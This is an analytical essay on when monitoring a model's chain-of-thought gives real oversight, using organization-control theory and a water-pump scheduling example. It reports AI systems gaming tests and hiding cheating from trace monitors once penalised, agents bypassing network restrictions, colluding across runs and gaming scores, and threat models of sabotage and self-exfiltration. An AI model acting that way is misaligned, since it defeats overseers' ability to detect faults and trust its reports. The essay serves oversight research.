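# When monitoring a model's reasoning counts as oversight

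## Reasoning traces, monitoring and what oversight requires

Many AI models now write pages of reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. This text is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The companies that build the models read it, mostly with automated systems, to catch misbehaviour, and researchers have also tried grading it during training. Both practices could help people supervise systems whose inner workings nobody can yet read directly. How much they help depends largely on what the reader is looking for and whether the reader would recognise it.

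Suppose an operations manager at a water company asks a model for a new overnight schedule for forty pumps that cuts the electricity bill without letting the pressure drop anywhere in the network. The model writes about six thousand words of reasoning. It tries one approach and abandons it, catches a mistake in its units, compares two candidate schedules and recommends the second. The manager, who could not have solved the problem herself, reads all of it, finds it clear and careful, and approves the schedule.

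If the model had dropped the constraint that protects one district on a hill halfway through, the sentence where this happened would have looked much like those around it, and she would very probably have approved that schedule too. If the trace had instead contained a remark that the pressure check was slow and the model could fake the result, she would have stopped the job at once, without knowing any hydraulics. Her reading of the trace is therefore a good check against faking but almost no check against the dropped constraint.

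### What a trace is and why models write one

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, the computation for each token passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result that emerges near the top of the stack can return to the lower layers only if the model writes it out as a token, which then becomes input for the next one. Any long enough chain of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to pass through the written text at some point. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from AI companies, government institutes and universities, describes the reasoning trace as a form of working memory.

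People first obtained traces by prompting ordinary models to think out loud, which improved the models' answers. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to do this at length through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded results. According to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), the first results that gave OpenAI confidence in scaling up this method came in mid-2023, within a research project called RLSlow. Models write traces because traces help them solve harder problems, and any use to a supervisor is a side effect.

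A trace is worth reading because of that origin. When someone prompts an ordinary model to explain itself, training has pushed that explanation, like everything else the model writes, to look helpful and harmless. In a reasoning model, the reward usually depends on the final answer, so training shapes the trace only through its contribution to that answer. As Korbak and colleagues point out, the trace can then contain things that training punishes in the answer, such as a plan to cheat.

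It also means that this training doesn't reward a trace for informing its reader. People can follow traces because models learn first from human writing and tend to keep using words roughly as humans do. Korbak and colleagues treat this as a default that holds for current systems but might not hold for later ones. The fluency that reassured the water manager also comes from early training on human writing, and a model can write a wrong step as fluently as a right one.

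### Monitoring, process supervision and outcome supervision

Developers can check a model's work in three ways. In outcome supervision, they grade only the final result and train the model on that grade. For the pump schedule, they might run each proposal through a simulator and score it on electricity and pressure without reading the trace. In process supervision, they grade the intermediate steps and train the model on those grades. A hydraulic engineer might mark the step that dropped the constraint as wrong, and training would make such steps rarer. Monitoring means reading the trace to detect faults. Developers send the verdict to someone who can block the action or investigate further, and they don't train the model on it. The monitor can be a person, but it is usually another model because there is so much text to read.

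The reason for keeping the verdict out of training comes from an experiment in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). The researchers gave a reasoning model partly written software projects and told it to make all the tests pass. A second model, GPT-4o, flagged attempts to get round the tests instead of doing the work. It caught far more of them when it saw the trace as well as the actions, since the reasoning model often stated its plan plainly ("Let's hack"). The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever the monitor raised a flag. The model cheated somewhat less and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor, which in this part of the experiment saw only the trace, missed almost all of the remaining cheating. OpenAI advised developers against putting strong training pressure on traces.

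That experiment penalized incriminating content, which is a narrow use of process supervision and perhaps an unusually bad one. Process supervision can also grade steps for correctness. Korbak and colleagues allow that this might make models reason in safer ways and might help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. But it requires a grader who knows which steps are correct.

In practice, monitoring and training are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. If a company shows traces to the people who rate its model's answers, the raters may reward traces that look pleasant. If engineers use a monitor's findings to fix training tasks that allowed cheating, they may end up selecting, over several training runs, for models whose cheating the monitor misses. Korbak and colleagues list both possibilities and say that nobody yet knows how much of this pressure traces can take before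 they stop being useful.

### Detecting a fault and being able to act on it

Regulations and company policies use the term "human oversight" of AI loosely, for arrangements that have little in common. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use supervision as the general term and divide it into control and oversight. Control consists of operational measures that act before or during the system's work to prevent a failure, such as a hard limit on pump speed. Oversight either takes place afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, repair them, and give people reasons to avoid future ones. Preventive oversight depends on control, because a reviewer who sees a failure coming needs some way to stop it.

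The manager's approval is a borderline case. Manheim and Homewood discuss a similar one, a factory line with a human quality inspector at the end, which they say can be described either as an automated line with a separate overseer or as a single system with a person inside it. They care less about the label than about whether the company can state the arrangement's purpose and how it achieves that purpose. A working definition based on their approach is that oversight is supervision that can detect a fault and change what happens because of it. After-the-fact review qualifies if it leads someone to reverse a decision or fix the system, but a log that nobody acts on does not.

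Detection comes first, and for Manheim and Homewood it depends on understanding. They give two reasons why a human reviewer misses a mistake. One is ordinary fallibility, which further review can reduce. The other is that the reviewer lacks the understanding needed to find that type of failure, which further review does not fix. Ten more managers with the same training, reading the same six thousand words, would most likely also approve.

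Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person instead. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what has to be true of someone who can do that reliably. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which risks are present, which interventions exist and what each would bring about.
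- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose, not perfect knowledge, but they are strict about causal power. A mere observer fails the condition, and so does someone who has only what they call pseudo-options, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or objecting in a workplace that ignores objections by default.

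The water manager does well on most of this list. She can refuse the schedule, she has read to the end, and she wants the taps to run. But she lacks part of the epistemic access. She could see from the trace what the model wrote on its way to the answer, but not whether the ninth step was the right one to take at that point, because that judgement needs a standard from outside the text. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in its framework, where monitoring means observing a system's behaviour and outputs against relevant benchmarks, such as performance thresholds, legal standards or professional norms.

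She lacks a standard for judging the model's reasoning, but one exists. The company could fix the arrangement by having a hydraulic engineer read the reasoning or by adding a test in a decent simulator. If she had asked the model whether the company should merge with its neighbour, it would be much less clear that anyone could say which steps of the reasoning were correct.

Other arrangements fail because the overseer lacks the power to intervene effectively. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI secretary that sorts, answers, declines and schedules dozens of messages an hour. Its owner may be an excellent judge of each reply, but if she approves every one before it goes out, she is doing the job herself again. If she looks only at weekly patterns, she learns of the damage after it has happened. Baum and colleagues propose that she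 set rules and escalation conditions before the agent starts, so that it hands over to her in the cases where her judgement matters. A perfectly legible reasoning trace would not solve her problem, because she would still not have time to review every message before it goes out.

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control, giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. The manager's case is a variant in which she has the means but lacks the knowledge to use them. Her signature may even do some harm if colleagues later in the process treat it as evidence that somebody checked the hydraulics. Manheim and Homewood conclude that stating there is a human in the loop demonstrates nothing by itself. Anyone who relies on the arrangement should argue that it can catch the particular failures in question.

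### The case for reading traces, and how far practice has gone

Korbak and colleagues offer such an argument for one family of failures. They call trace monitoring a new and fragile opportunity, and they hope to detect the intent to misbehave. The stronger part of their argument concerns necessity. The gravest things an AI system might do, such as sabotaging a project or copying itself out of its developer's control unnoticed, probably take long planning, and long planning has to pass through the trace. The weaker part concerns propensity, since a model often writes its plan down even when it doesn't need to. Monitoring that relies on propensity can catch misconduct that people would otherwise miss, but a clean trace is then poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

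They acknowledge that monitoring has gaps. Some dangerous acts need little reasoning. A trace may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and there is separate evidence that traces can mislead about how a model reached its answer. New designs might also let models reason at length in internal numbers instead of words. They therefore recommend using monitoring as only one layer among several, measuring how well it works, and taking care not to lose the ability to monitor by accident.

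The large developers have mostly taken this up. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an issue brief from the industry's safety body, endorses trace monitoring as a layer of defence and asks developers, other things being equal, not to train traces to "look nice". OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out a sequence for monitoring the company's internal traffic, with probes on the model's activations, a model that reviews the work, an investigating agent, further automated investigation, and finally human responders who can intervene. Those responders supply causal power in Sterz and colleagues' sense. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* provides evidence for including traces in what the reviewer reads. Monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read the trace, and longer traces made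 models easier to monitor.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) call monitorability, the degree to which a monitor can tell specified facts about a model's conduct, a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases. These are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. The researchers expect monitorability to decline. Their study tracked two proxies for it: how well models solve problems without writing a trace, and how far they can control what the trace contains. Stronger base models and some design changes improved models' ability to solve problems without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase their control over its contents. The researchers acknowledge that both proxies are imperfect, but both suggest that models become harder to monitor as they grow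 more capable. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) had already raised the concern in September, reporting that OpenAI's new model appeared to do less of its thinking out loud.

Most of this debate is about whether the trace will stay readable and honest. The water manager's trace was both, as far as anyone could tell, and she still could not have caught the dropped constraint. The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes monitoring as a way to identify "harmful intent or flawed reasoning" before a model acts. A reader who knows the rules can often spot harmful intent, but spotting flawed reasoning requires knowing what sound reasoning on that task would look like. Students of organizations have long observed that for some kinds of work nobody knows this. Supervisors may still check such work, but their checking becomes a ritual when they would reach nearly the same verdict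 whether or not the work was sound. For which tasks and which faults does reading or grading a model's reasoning give a supervisor real control, and how could the supervisor find out?

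## How organization theory sorts tasks by what a supervisor can judge

Sociologists met a version of this problem in the 1960s, when they tried to explain why some organizations rely on detailed rules and close supervision while others largely leave their staff alone. Many looked for the answer in what they called technology, meaning the work itself and what people know about how to do it. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out one of the best-known versions of this idea in a 1967 article, "A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations".

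Perrow asked how often people doing any kind of work meet a case that their usual procedure doesn't cover, and whether there is then a known way to work out what to do. He called the search for a solution analyzable if someone can carry it out by logical steps, for instance with a manual or a calculation. In unanalyzable work, people rely on intuition, guesswork or experience that they can't fully put into words. Talking About Organizations' *Comparative Analysis of Organizations*, a podcast episode about Perrow's article, describes both variables as central to the research that followed.

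Together the two questions give four types of work, and Perrow matched each with an industry:

- Routine work has few exceptions, and people can analyze those that arise. His examples were large steel mills and factories that make screws and bolts.
- Engineering work has many exceptions, but people can analyze them. A maker of heavy machinery may never build the same machine twice, yet its engineers can calculate what each order needs.
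- Craft work has few exceptions, but no reliable method for dealing with them. Perrow's example was specialty glass.
- Nonroutine work has many exceptions and no reliable method. Here he put the aerospace industry.

Varied work can be easier to check than repetitive work. Engineering is varied, but a second engineer can check the calculations for a crane that nobody has built before. Craft work is more repetitive, yet when a familiar piece of glass keeps cracking, a second glassmaker may have only a hunch about the cause to compare with the first one's hunch.

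Perrow wanted to explain how organizations are structured, and his second question is about the worker who has to find a solution. A supervisor has the further problem of judging from outside whether the worker has done the job well.

### Judging the steps or judging the result

James Thompson, another organization theorist, came closer to the supervisor's problem in a book also published in 1967. *Task Conceptions and Work Arrangements*, by Scott, Dornbusch and colleagues, reports that he proposed classifying tasks by how complete people's knowledge of cause and effect is. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) then built a table that matches tasks with ways of controlling them.

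Ouchi assumes that a supervisor can measure essentially two things, what people do and the results. Measuring what people do helps only if somebody understands how the work turns effort and materials into results, which Ouchi calls knowledge of the transformation process. Measuring results requires some way to tell a good result from a bad one. Each of these conditions can be met or unmet, and Ouchi gives an example for each of the four combinations.

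| | Perfect knowledge of the process | Imperfect knowledge of the process |
|---|---|---|
| High ability to measure outputs | Measure behaviour or output (Apollo program) | Measure output (women's boutique) |
| Low ability to measure outputs | Measure behaviour (tin can plant) | Ritual and ceremony, "clan" control (research laboratory) |

In the tin can plant, the company understands its process perfectly. If someone watches the workers and machines and sees that every step is done as prescribed, the company knows the cans are good without inspecting them. This depends heavily on the company's understanding being perfect. If the quality of the cans also depends on something nobody has thought to prescribe, such as an impurity in the metal, the cans may leak even when every step is done correctly.

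Watching steps also takes a lot of work. Ouchi notes that to use a rule, a manager has to observe performance, assign a value to it, and compare that value with the rule. He had spent two years working with the parts distribution division of a large company, where 22 people in purchasing bought about 100,000 different items a year from about 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouses had about 1,400 employees, roughly 150 of them managers. Part of the difference in staffing must come from the physical work of moving boxes, but Ouchi attributes much of it to control. The warehouse foremen had to watch people work, whereas the buyers could compare prices from several manufacturers and didn't have to work out whether each one made its parts efficiently.

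The boutique is the opposite of the can plant. Nobody can write down what makes a fashion buyer successful, so no rules would guarantee good choices. But the owner can measure each buyer's sales and profit margins, how quickly the stock sold, and how far the shop had to mark down the leftover dresses. The owner can use those figures to order corrections without knowing how to choose dresses well. Watching the buyer choose them would add little.

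Ouchi thinks a supervisor could have controlled the Apollo program by monitoring the steps or by judging the result. The engineers could specify every step needed to take a crewed capsule to the moon and back, and it would be clear whether the capsule had returned. An organization would normally pick the cheaper method, but a single failure would have been too damaging, so the program had hundreds of ground controllers follow every step.

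This example shows that a result can be easy to measure but of little use to a supervisor. The capsule's return was a perfect test of the work, but it came too late for anyone to prevent a disaster. Ouchi's single scale for measuring outputs therefore combines several things a supervisor may need to separate, including how clear the result is, how soon it arrives and how much it costs to obtain.

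Delay also explains where he puts the research laboratory. He accepts that a company can eventually measure how successful a discovery was, but people may take ten, twenty or even fifty years to appreciate it fully. Nobody can state rules of behaviour that would lead a scientist to a breakthrough, so the company can't usefully judge the steps, and many of the scientists may have retired before it can judge the result.

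Ouchi warns against measuring something like the number of patents each scientist files when reliable measurement isn't possible. He argues that a control system based on measurement is then likely to reward a narrow range of maladaptive behaviour, and that the organization eventually declines. The laboratory he describes relies instead on ceremony and on choosing its scientists carefully.

### Three ways of knowing how the work is done

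Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, uses "task programmability" as another name for Ouchi's knowledge of the transformation process. Both sound much like Perrow's analyzability. For many purposes the differences among the three don't matter, but they do matter to someone checking a piece of reasoning.

Perrow's term describes the search a worker makes when something unexpected happens. Ouchi's term describes whether anyone knows which steps produce the desired result. In Eisenhardt's version, a task is programmable if an employer can define the right behaviours explicitly, which makes them easy to measure.

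Perrow's and Eisenhardt's criteria classify the crane engineer's work differently. Every crane is different, so an employer could not write a script for designing the next one, and the task is not very programmable in Eisenhardt's sense. It is still analyzable in Perrow's sense, and a competent colleague can mark each calculation right or wrong after the engineer has made it. Step-by-step checking is therefore sensible here, although anyone who used programmability as the test would conclude that it was hopeless.

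Eisenhardt's term and Ouchi's apply differently to a call centre. The company can prescribe every sentence its staff say and check the recordings for compliance, so the job is highly programmable in Eisenhardt's sense. But the company may not know whether the script solves customers' problems. Its supervisors would then measure behaviour precisely without learning much about the quality of the work. Ouchi's account excludes this case because he requires the people who write the rules to know which rules produce the performance they want.

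The useful definition for supervising a model combines ideas from Ouchi and Perrow. A task is analyzable when the supervisor knows which steps lead to a good result, so that somebody can judge the steps right or wrong. The link between steps and results comes from Ouchi, and the idea that people may have to work out the right steps in each case comes from Perrow. The steps don't need to be written down in advance, and they usually won't be when a model is solving unfamiliar problems.

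### Two meanings of ritual

Ouchi argues that when an organization can measure neither behaviour nor output, it can only choose able and committed people and then keep rewarding the attitudes that are likely to lead to success. He therefore disagrees with the view that the rituals in laboratories, hospitals, schools and investment banks are a waste of time.

In Ouchi's example of a laboratory, the company hires a few scientists whose long professional training has taught them to share certain values and respect certain ceremonies. The laboratory continues these ceremonies. Senior members "haze" newcomers in seminars, and everyone attends meetings of professional societies and writes for learned journals. Ouchi writes that the ceremonies remind people what they are supposed to be trying to achieve, "even if they can't tell ...".

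He calls this clan control, where a clan is a group whose members have learned the same values so thoroughly that their goals roughly match the organization's. Hospitals rely on something similar. Even a dedicated attempt to audit each person's performance would fail in much of a hospital, because the work is ambiguous and people do it in teams. Doctors and nurses therefore train for a long time in values as well as skills, and their certification covers both.

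So ritual in Ouchi's sense influences the people in an organization, but he says explicitly that it can monitor or evaluate only their attitudes, values and beliefs. It also needs a stable membership, because people usually acquire values more slowly than skills. A laboratory that replaced half its scientists every year would lose most of the benefit, however many seminars it held.

*Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (Ouchi, 1980) adds two qualifications. First, members of a clan do evaluate one another's performance by reading subtle signals, which is possible among close colleagues, but they can't translate these signals into explicit measures that an outsider could verify. Second, because a clan has no close auditing, it has little protection against a member who doesn't share its goals. Clan control can tolerate a great deal of ambiguity about performance, provided that members' aims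 already agree.

When they don't agree and nobody can evaluate the work either, Ouchi says he can only speculate, but he thinks this may be the case that the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in 1977, in a paper on formal structure as "myth and ceremony". Their main example was the school system. As Ouchi summarizes the argument, school systems have no effective prices, no effective bureaucratic control and no consistent internal culture. Nobody knows whether they are pursuing their goals. They survive because society accepts those goals as necessary and doesn't demand evidence of performance.

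Meyer and Rowan argue that inspection in such an organization is ceremonial and serves to protect the organization's legitimacy. It assures parents, officials and staff that the school is a proper one and is properly run. In their view, a searching inspection could even do harm, since it might expose how loosely the official structure is connected to what happens in classrooms.

Ouchi did not distinguish the two ideas at first. In 1979 he cited Meyer and Rowan to support his account of ceremony in clans, but a year later he treated purely ceremonial control as what may remain when a clan fails.

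Ritual supervision, where the verdict hardly depends on the work, is much closer to Meyer and Rowan's sense of "ritual" than to Ouchi's. A seminar that teaches young researchers to care about evidence can work on Ouchi's terms even if nobody there can tell which projects will succeed. It becomes ritual supervision if the director tells the board that the seminar has verified the projects.

A check can be a ritual under this definition without anyone being cynical, even when the person carrying it out is trying hard. Meyer and Rowan explain only why an organization might keep up an inspection that finds nothing. The water manager read all six thousand words because she wanted to catch mistakes, but her approval was still a ritual with respect to the dropped constraint.

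### The economists' reply: information is for sale

Economists who study delegation object to sorting tasks this way. In agency theory, a principal hands work to an agent with different preferences. If the principal can see what the agent does, the best contract pays for the agreed behaviour. If not, the agent may shirk, and the principal can either pay for results or buy information about the agent's behaviour through budgeting systems, cost accounting or another layer of managers.

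The organization theorists had left out a cost of paying for results. Results depend partly on luck, competitors, government policy and the weather. Eisenhardt points out that good outcomes can follow poor efforts and the reverse, and that an agent who bears this risk will normally want extra pay. For a supervisor who only wants to know whether the work was sound, a single good result may be weak evidence.

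Ouchi treats what a supervisor can observe as a feature of the task, while agency theorists think it depends on how much the organization spends on supervision. Eisenhardt suggests that with enough measures, an organization could evaluate behaviour in even the jobs that are hardest to observe.

She is right that a task's place in the table isn't permanent. But an organization may not know what its agent did, or it may know that and still not know whether it was a good thing to do. Budgets, reports and extra managers mostly address the first problem. A company could film its research laboratory day and night, learn which experiments each scientist ran and for how long, and be no closer to knowing which of them would lead to a product. A reasoning trace also mainly provides information about what the agent did, though it provides an unusual amount and takes little effort to obtain.

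Money can sometimes help with the second problem too. The organization can hire someone who understands the work, if such a person exists, as the water company could hire a hydraulic engineer. It can also pay for research into the process, which over the years will replace some of the guesswork with method. But if nobody has the knowledge yet, hiring will not help, and the research may not finish before the decision has to be made.

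### What the studies found

Eisenhardt tested a combination of the two theories by using it to predict how shops paid their salespeople. She approached all 95 specialty stores in a suburban shopping centre in the San Francisco Bay Area and got usable answers from 54. The stores had about eight employees on average and sold goods ranging from cheese to cameras. She counted a salary or hourly wage as control by behaviour, because the store was paying people to do the job as the manager wanted. If the pay plan included sales commission, she counted it as control by outcome.

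She measured programmability by how much service a sale involved. She asked how much help the staff gave, how much effort customers put into choosing, how many minutes a salesperson spent with a typical buyer, and how long a new employee took to learn the job. She reasoned that jobs involving more service were harder to prescribe and monitor, because service varies with the customer, the product and the time of day. She also measured how easily managers could watch their staff, how costly a commission scheme would be to run, and how risky the line of business was.

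The four factors together classified 45 of the 54 pay plans correctly, or 83%. Guessing that every store paid a salary would have classified 33 correctly, or 61%. Programmability was the strongest predictor by a wide margin. Stores where selling took more service were more likely to pay commission, as both Ouchi's table and agency theory predict. Business risk had the weakest effect. Eisenhardt also checked whether the price of the goods or the proportion of men on the sales staff explained the pattern, and neither did.

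This is decent evidence that the nature of a task affects how managers control it. But the sample is small and comes from a single shopping centre, and the 83% measures fit to stores already in the sample, which is easier than predicting new ones. Some of the causation might also run the other way, since a salesperson on commission has a reason to spend longer with each customer.

Eisenhardt also found that stores in small chains, where commissions were expensive to administer, tended to supervise staff more closely instead. She concludes that supervising steps and rewarding results can substitute for each other, contrary to what Ouchi and Maryann Maguire argued in 1975. She may well be right about getting people to make an effort, though the two are less interchangeable for detecting faults. A salesperson who lies to customers may have excellent sales figures, but a manager standing nearby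 would notice the lie.

The greater limitation is that pay plans show what managers choose, which may differ from what works. Eisenhardt partly addresses this by studying retailing, which she picked because it resembles a competitive market, where a model of efficient behaviour should describe what firms actually do. A store that has stayed in business presumably has a pay plan that is at least tolerable, but its manager may still be unable to tell good selling from bad.

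In *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations*, Kirsch (1996) surveyed 96 participants in 32 information systems development projects, where the work was much harder to prescribe. Earlier theories had mostly concentrated on the task. Ouchi, for example, writes about what "we" understand of a process without asking who "we" are. Kirsch argues that this leaves the theory incomplete for complex, nonroutine work, and that knowledge of the task is a key factor in which type of control people use.

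The survey supports the argument. The amount of behaviour control depended on how much people monitored the developers' behaviour in combination with how much the project's sponsor knew about systems development, not on monitoring alone. The use of outcome control depended on how much people monitored behaviour and whether they could measure outcomes.

The same project can therefore belong in the left-hand column of Ouchi's table for a sponsor who used to build such systems and in the right-hand column for one who never has. Kirsch's results are about which controls people use, so they don't establish that the knowledgeable sponsors caught more mistakes. But they suggest that any classification of a task should specify who will judge the work.

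The evidence is thinnest for clan control, the research laboratory's cell in the table. Eisenhardt left it out because the salespeople in her study were young and seldom stayed long, so shared values were unlikely to play much part. Kirsch included it and found no relationship between clan control and any of the factors that were supposed to predict it.

In *Management control systems in research and development organizations*, Abernethy and Brownell (1997) studied research and development because clan control ought to matter most there. They used Perrow's model to describe the tasks, and compared accounting controls, behaviour controls and personnel controls, such as how the organization selects and trains people. Controls other than accounting, especially personnel controls, contributed to the organizations' effectiveness.

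Unlike a pay plan, this is evidence about what works, and it supports Ouchi's view that choosing and shaping people has a real effect. It still doesn't give a supervisor a way to recognise a bad project. A laboratory can do well because it hired good scientists, even if its director can't tell which of this year's experiments rest on a mistake.

### Who decides what kind of task it is

Perrow and Thompson both assumed that organizations try to fit their arrangements to their work. Scott and colleagues doubt that organizations do so reliably, because people in them also pursue their own interests, defend their departments and overlook information. Their report questions two other assumptions that affect how to use the classification.

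An organization, or even a single job, can involve more than one kind of technology. A physician carries out many types of task, which differ widely in their methods and state of knowledge. Scott and colleagues therefore recommend classifying a particular task or a cluster of related ones. On this view, Ouchi's laboratory contains plenty of analyzable work. Perhaps nobody can say which line of research will succeed, but a chemist can say whether a colleague prepared a solution at the wrong concentration, and a statistician can say whether the analysis used the wrong test.

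The other assumption is that everyone agrees about what the work is like. Scott and colleagues conclude from some early studies that the people closest to a task are the most impressed by how much the cases vary, how imperfect the standard procedures are and how much is unknown. The same work looks more predictable to administrators further away. For example, a teacher sees pupils with different needs, while the school's administrators see a year group that has to move on to the next class.

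Teachers who describe their work as unpredictable are also arguing for the freedom to use their own judgement, and administrators who describe it as uniform are also arguing for the right to decide how it is done. Scott and colleagues expect the more powerful group's description to prevail, whether or not it is more accurate. In most organizations, that means the people who design the checks see the work from a distance, where it looks most regular, and are likely to overestimate how much of it a reviewer can mark right or wrong.

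## Name the fault and classify the task

A supervisor can guard against that overestimate by rating one narrow check at a time instead of a whole job. She first names the fault the check should catch, then works out whether anyone could recognise it from the steps, the result, both or neither.

### Three kinds of fault

Misconduct means breaking a stated rule about how to work. Error means taking a wrong step. Poor judgement means choosing a worse course where no rule or known method decides. For the water company's model, faking the pressure check would have been misconduct, and dropping the hill district's constraint was an error. If the manager had asked about the merger and the model had recommended a bad one after careful and accurate reasoning, that would have been poor judgement.

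Dropping the constraint was a task error rather than a breach of a conduct rule. The manager's instruction to keep pressure steady everywhere described what the schedule had to achieve, and the model fell short of it by mistake. Conduct rules cover things like faking results, deleting records or sending data outside the company.

Misconduct in this sense doesn't require intent, although workplace research usually does. *Workerville* (2026), which adapts that research to AI agents, starts from a definition of counterproductive behaviour as intentional behaviour that harms the legitimate interests of an organization or its members. But a model's intent is hard to establish, and a supervisor needs to stop the model deleting customer records whether or not it meant harm. The drawback of ignoring intent is that a clumsy breach counts the same as a deliberate one, although the deliberate one is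 a worse sign for the future.

Someone also has to state the rules. In the basic situation that *Workerville* describes, the person assigning the task specifies its objectives, its safety constraints and the criteria for the output. A supervisor who specifies only the objective can't check the trace for misconduct, however odd it looks. Vague rules are only slightly better. A reader can compare a trace with "do not email customers without approval", but "act responsibly" leaves the reader to decide what counts as responsible. Ouchi expected qualitative rules to cost more to administer than quantitative ones.

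The line between error and poor judgement shifts as people learn more. In chess, computers have worked out every position with seven or fewer pieces, so anyone can look up which move gave up a win. With twenty pieces on the board, two grandmasters may disagree about a quiet move, and the player who made it may never find out whether it lost the game.

### Seeing a step and knowing whether it is right

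A reasoning trace makes it easy to see what a model did, but the supervisor also needs a standard to judge each step. The trace may include one, such as "pressure must stay above 20 metres", but she still has to know whether 20 metres is correct.

Both conditions in Ouchi's four-cell table, knowledge of the process and the ability to measure outputs, concern standards, not how easily the supervisor can watch the work. A longer or clearer trace therefore can't by itself move a check from the right-hand column to the left. Traces could help indirectly if researchers compared thousands of them with the results and learned which steps tend to work. That would add to knowledge of the process, but it would be possible only where researchers could measure results.

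People can see even a plain breach of the rules and misjudge it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions between May and July 2026 and communicated across runs that should have stayed separate. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of agents at around 1,200 and describes an unsanctioned message board that they used to try to game their scores.

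A reader without a standard may judge the text by how it looks, which is unreliable. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that these systems fail less often through visible errors than through fluent output that conceals drift.

### Rating the check instead of the job

In the purchasing department that Ouchi studied, the manager judged the buyers' decisions mostly by whether they had kept costs down, but also reminded every buyer never to accept a gift from a supplier. The manager couldn't reliably detect a breach of that rule from prices, because a buyer could take gifts from the cheapest supplier. The job therefore needed checks on both results and conduct, with different evidence for each.

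A coding job is similar. If the instructions forbid changing the tests, a reader who knows little about software can check the list of changed files to see whether the model edited them. But even experienced engineers may disagree about whether it chose a sensible structure for the program. Labeling the whole job analyzable or unanalyzable will therefore be wrong for one of these checks.

Scott and colleagues recommend classifying tasks or clusters of tasks instead of whole jobs, but even a single task can be too large a unit. Barres and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who has to determine the service dates of a group of staff after a merger. The work may be technically trivial, but the correct answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, and some of these sources may conflict.

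If a model did this work and left a clear trace, a reader could confirm the date arithmetic in seconds. To check whether the model had started from the right date, the reader would also need the merger agreement. If the handbook and the agreement conflicted, and nothing settled which one prevailed, the model's choice between them would be a matter of judgement.

A usable description of a check includes the piece of work, the fault and the person who will judge it. "Can we verify the service dates?" is too vague to rate, but a specific enough version would be "Can our payroll officer tell from the trace and the merger agreement whether the model used the wrong start date?"

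### Questions about the steps

Organization researchers have measured analyzability with questionnaires since at least 1983, when Withey, Daft and Cooper published a scale for Perrow's two variables. *Examining the Moderating Effects of Work Unit Size and Task Analyzability* (Brown and Paz-Aparicio, 2021) used four items based on that scale. Respondents judge whether there is a clearly known way to do the main types of work, a defined body of knowledge to guide it, an understandable sequence of steps, and established procedures to rely on. In the 2021 study, 149 professionals in Lima rated their own work from 1 to 5, and the average was about 3.8.

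Answers to the four items were consistent with each other, with a reliability score of 0.86 out of 1, so the items probably measure one thing. This doesn't show that the professionals rated their work correctly. The scale has two drawbacks for supervising models. Workers rate their own work, but here the knowledge of the person judging the work matters. The item about established procedures would also give a low score to varied but analyzable work, such as designing cranes.

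Three questions adapt the idea to a check on a model's reasoning:

- Is there a known sequence of steps, or a known method for working one out?
- Do independent experts mark the same step as wrong?
- Can somebody list the valid routes to a good result?

People say yes to the question about known steps too easily, so the supervisor should ask to see the manual, textbook or worked example.

She can try the question about experts in an afternoon by giving two of them the same ten traces and asking each, separately, to mark the first wrong step. Agreement on the step is much stronger evidence that both are applying a real standard than agreement that a trace is unsound. Two people guessing at random would agree on the verdict half the time, but would pick the same step out of forty only once in forty tries. Even agreement on the step isn't proof, because experts with the same training can share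 a mistake. If they often mark different steps, at least one of them is often wrong, and the supervisor can't tell which.

The question about routes matters because a model may solve a problem in a way the reader has never seen. A reader who knows only one correct method may reject a good step because it is unfamiliar, or give up and approve whatever looks tidy. The list can consist of general rules. For example, a mathematics teacher can't foresee every proof a student might write but knows what makes each line valid.

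Brown and Paz-Aparicio list four features from earlier research that make a task complex: several paths to the result, several results that people want, conflict among those results, and uncertainty about which path leads where. Several paths mostly mean more work for a checker. Conflicting aims are a deeper problem, because no hydraulic method can determine how much reliability a town should give up for a lower electricity bill unless someone has already decided what reliability is worth. If nobody has, a bad trade-off is poor judgement, and a checker has no standard for marking the step wrong.

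If the answers are mostly yes, the check belongs in the left-hand column of Ouchi's table. For misconduct, the supervisor only needs to ask exactly what the rule forbids and whether two readers would agree that the model did it. For poor judgement, the steps by definition provide no standard, so she can go straight to the result.

### Questions about the result

A delay matters when the result arrives too late for the supervisor to act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that meaningful control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. If a simulator shows low pressure this afternoon, the manager can reject tonight's schedule, but if residents report it tomorrow morning, she can only use the information to supervise the next one.

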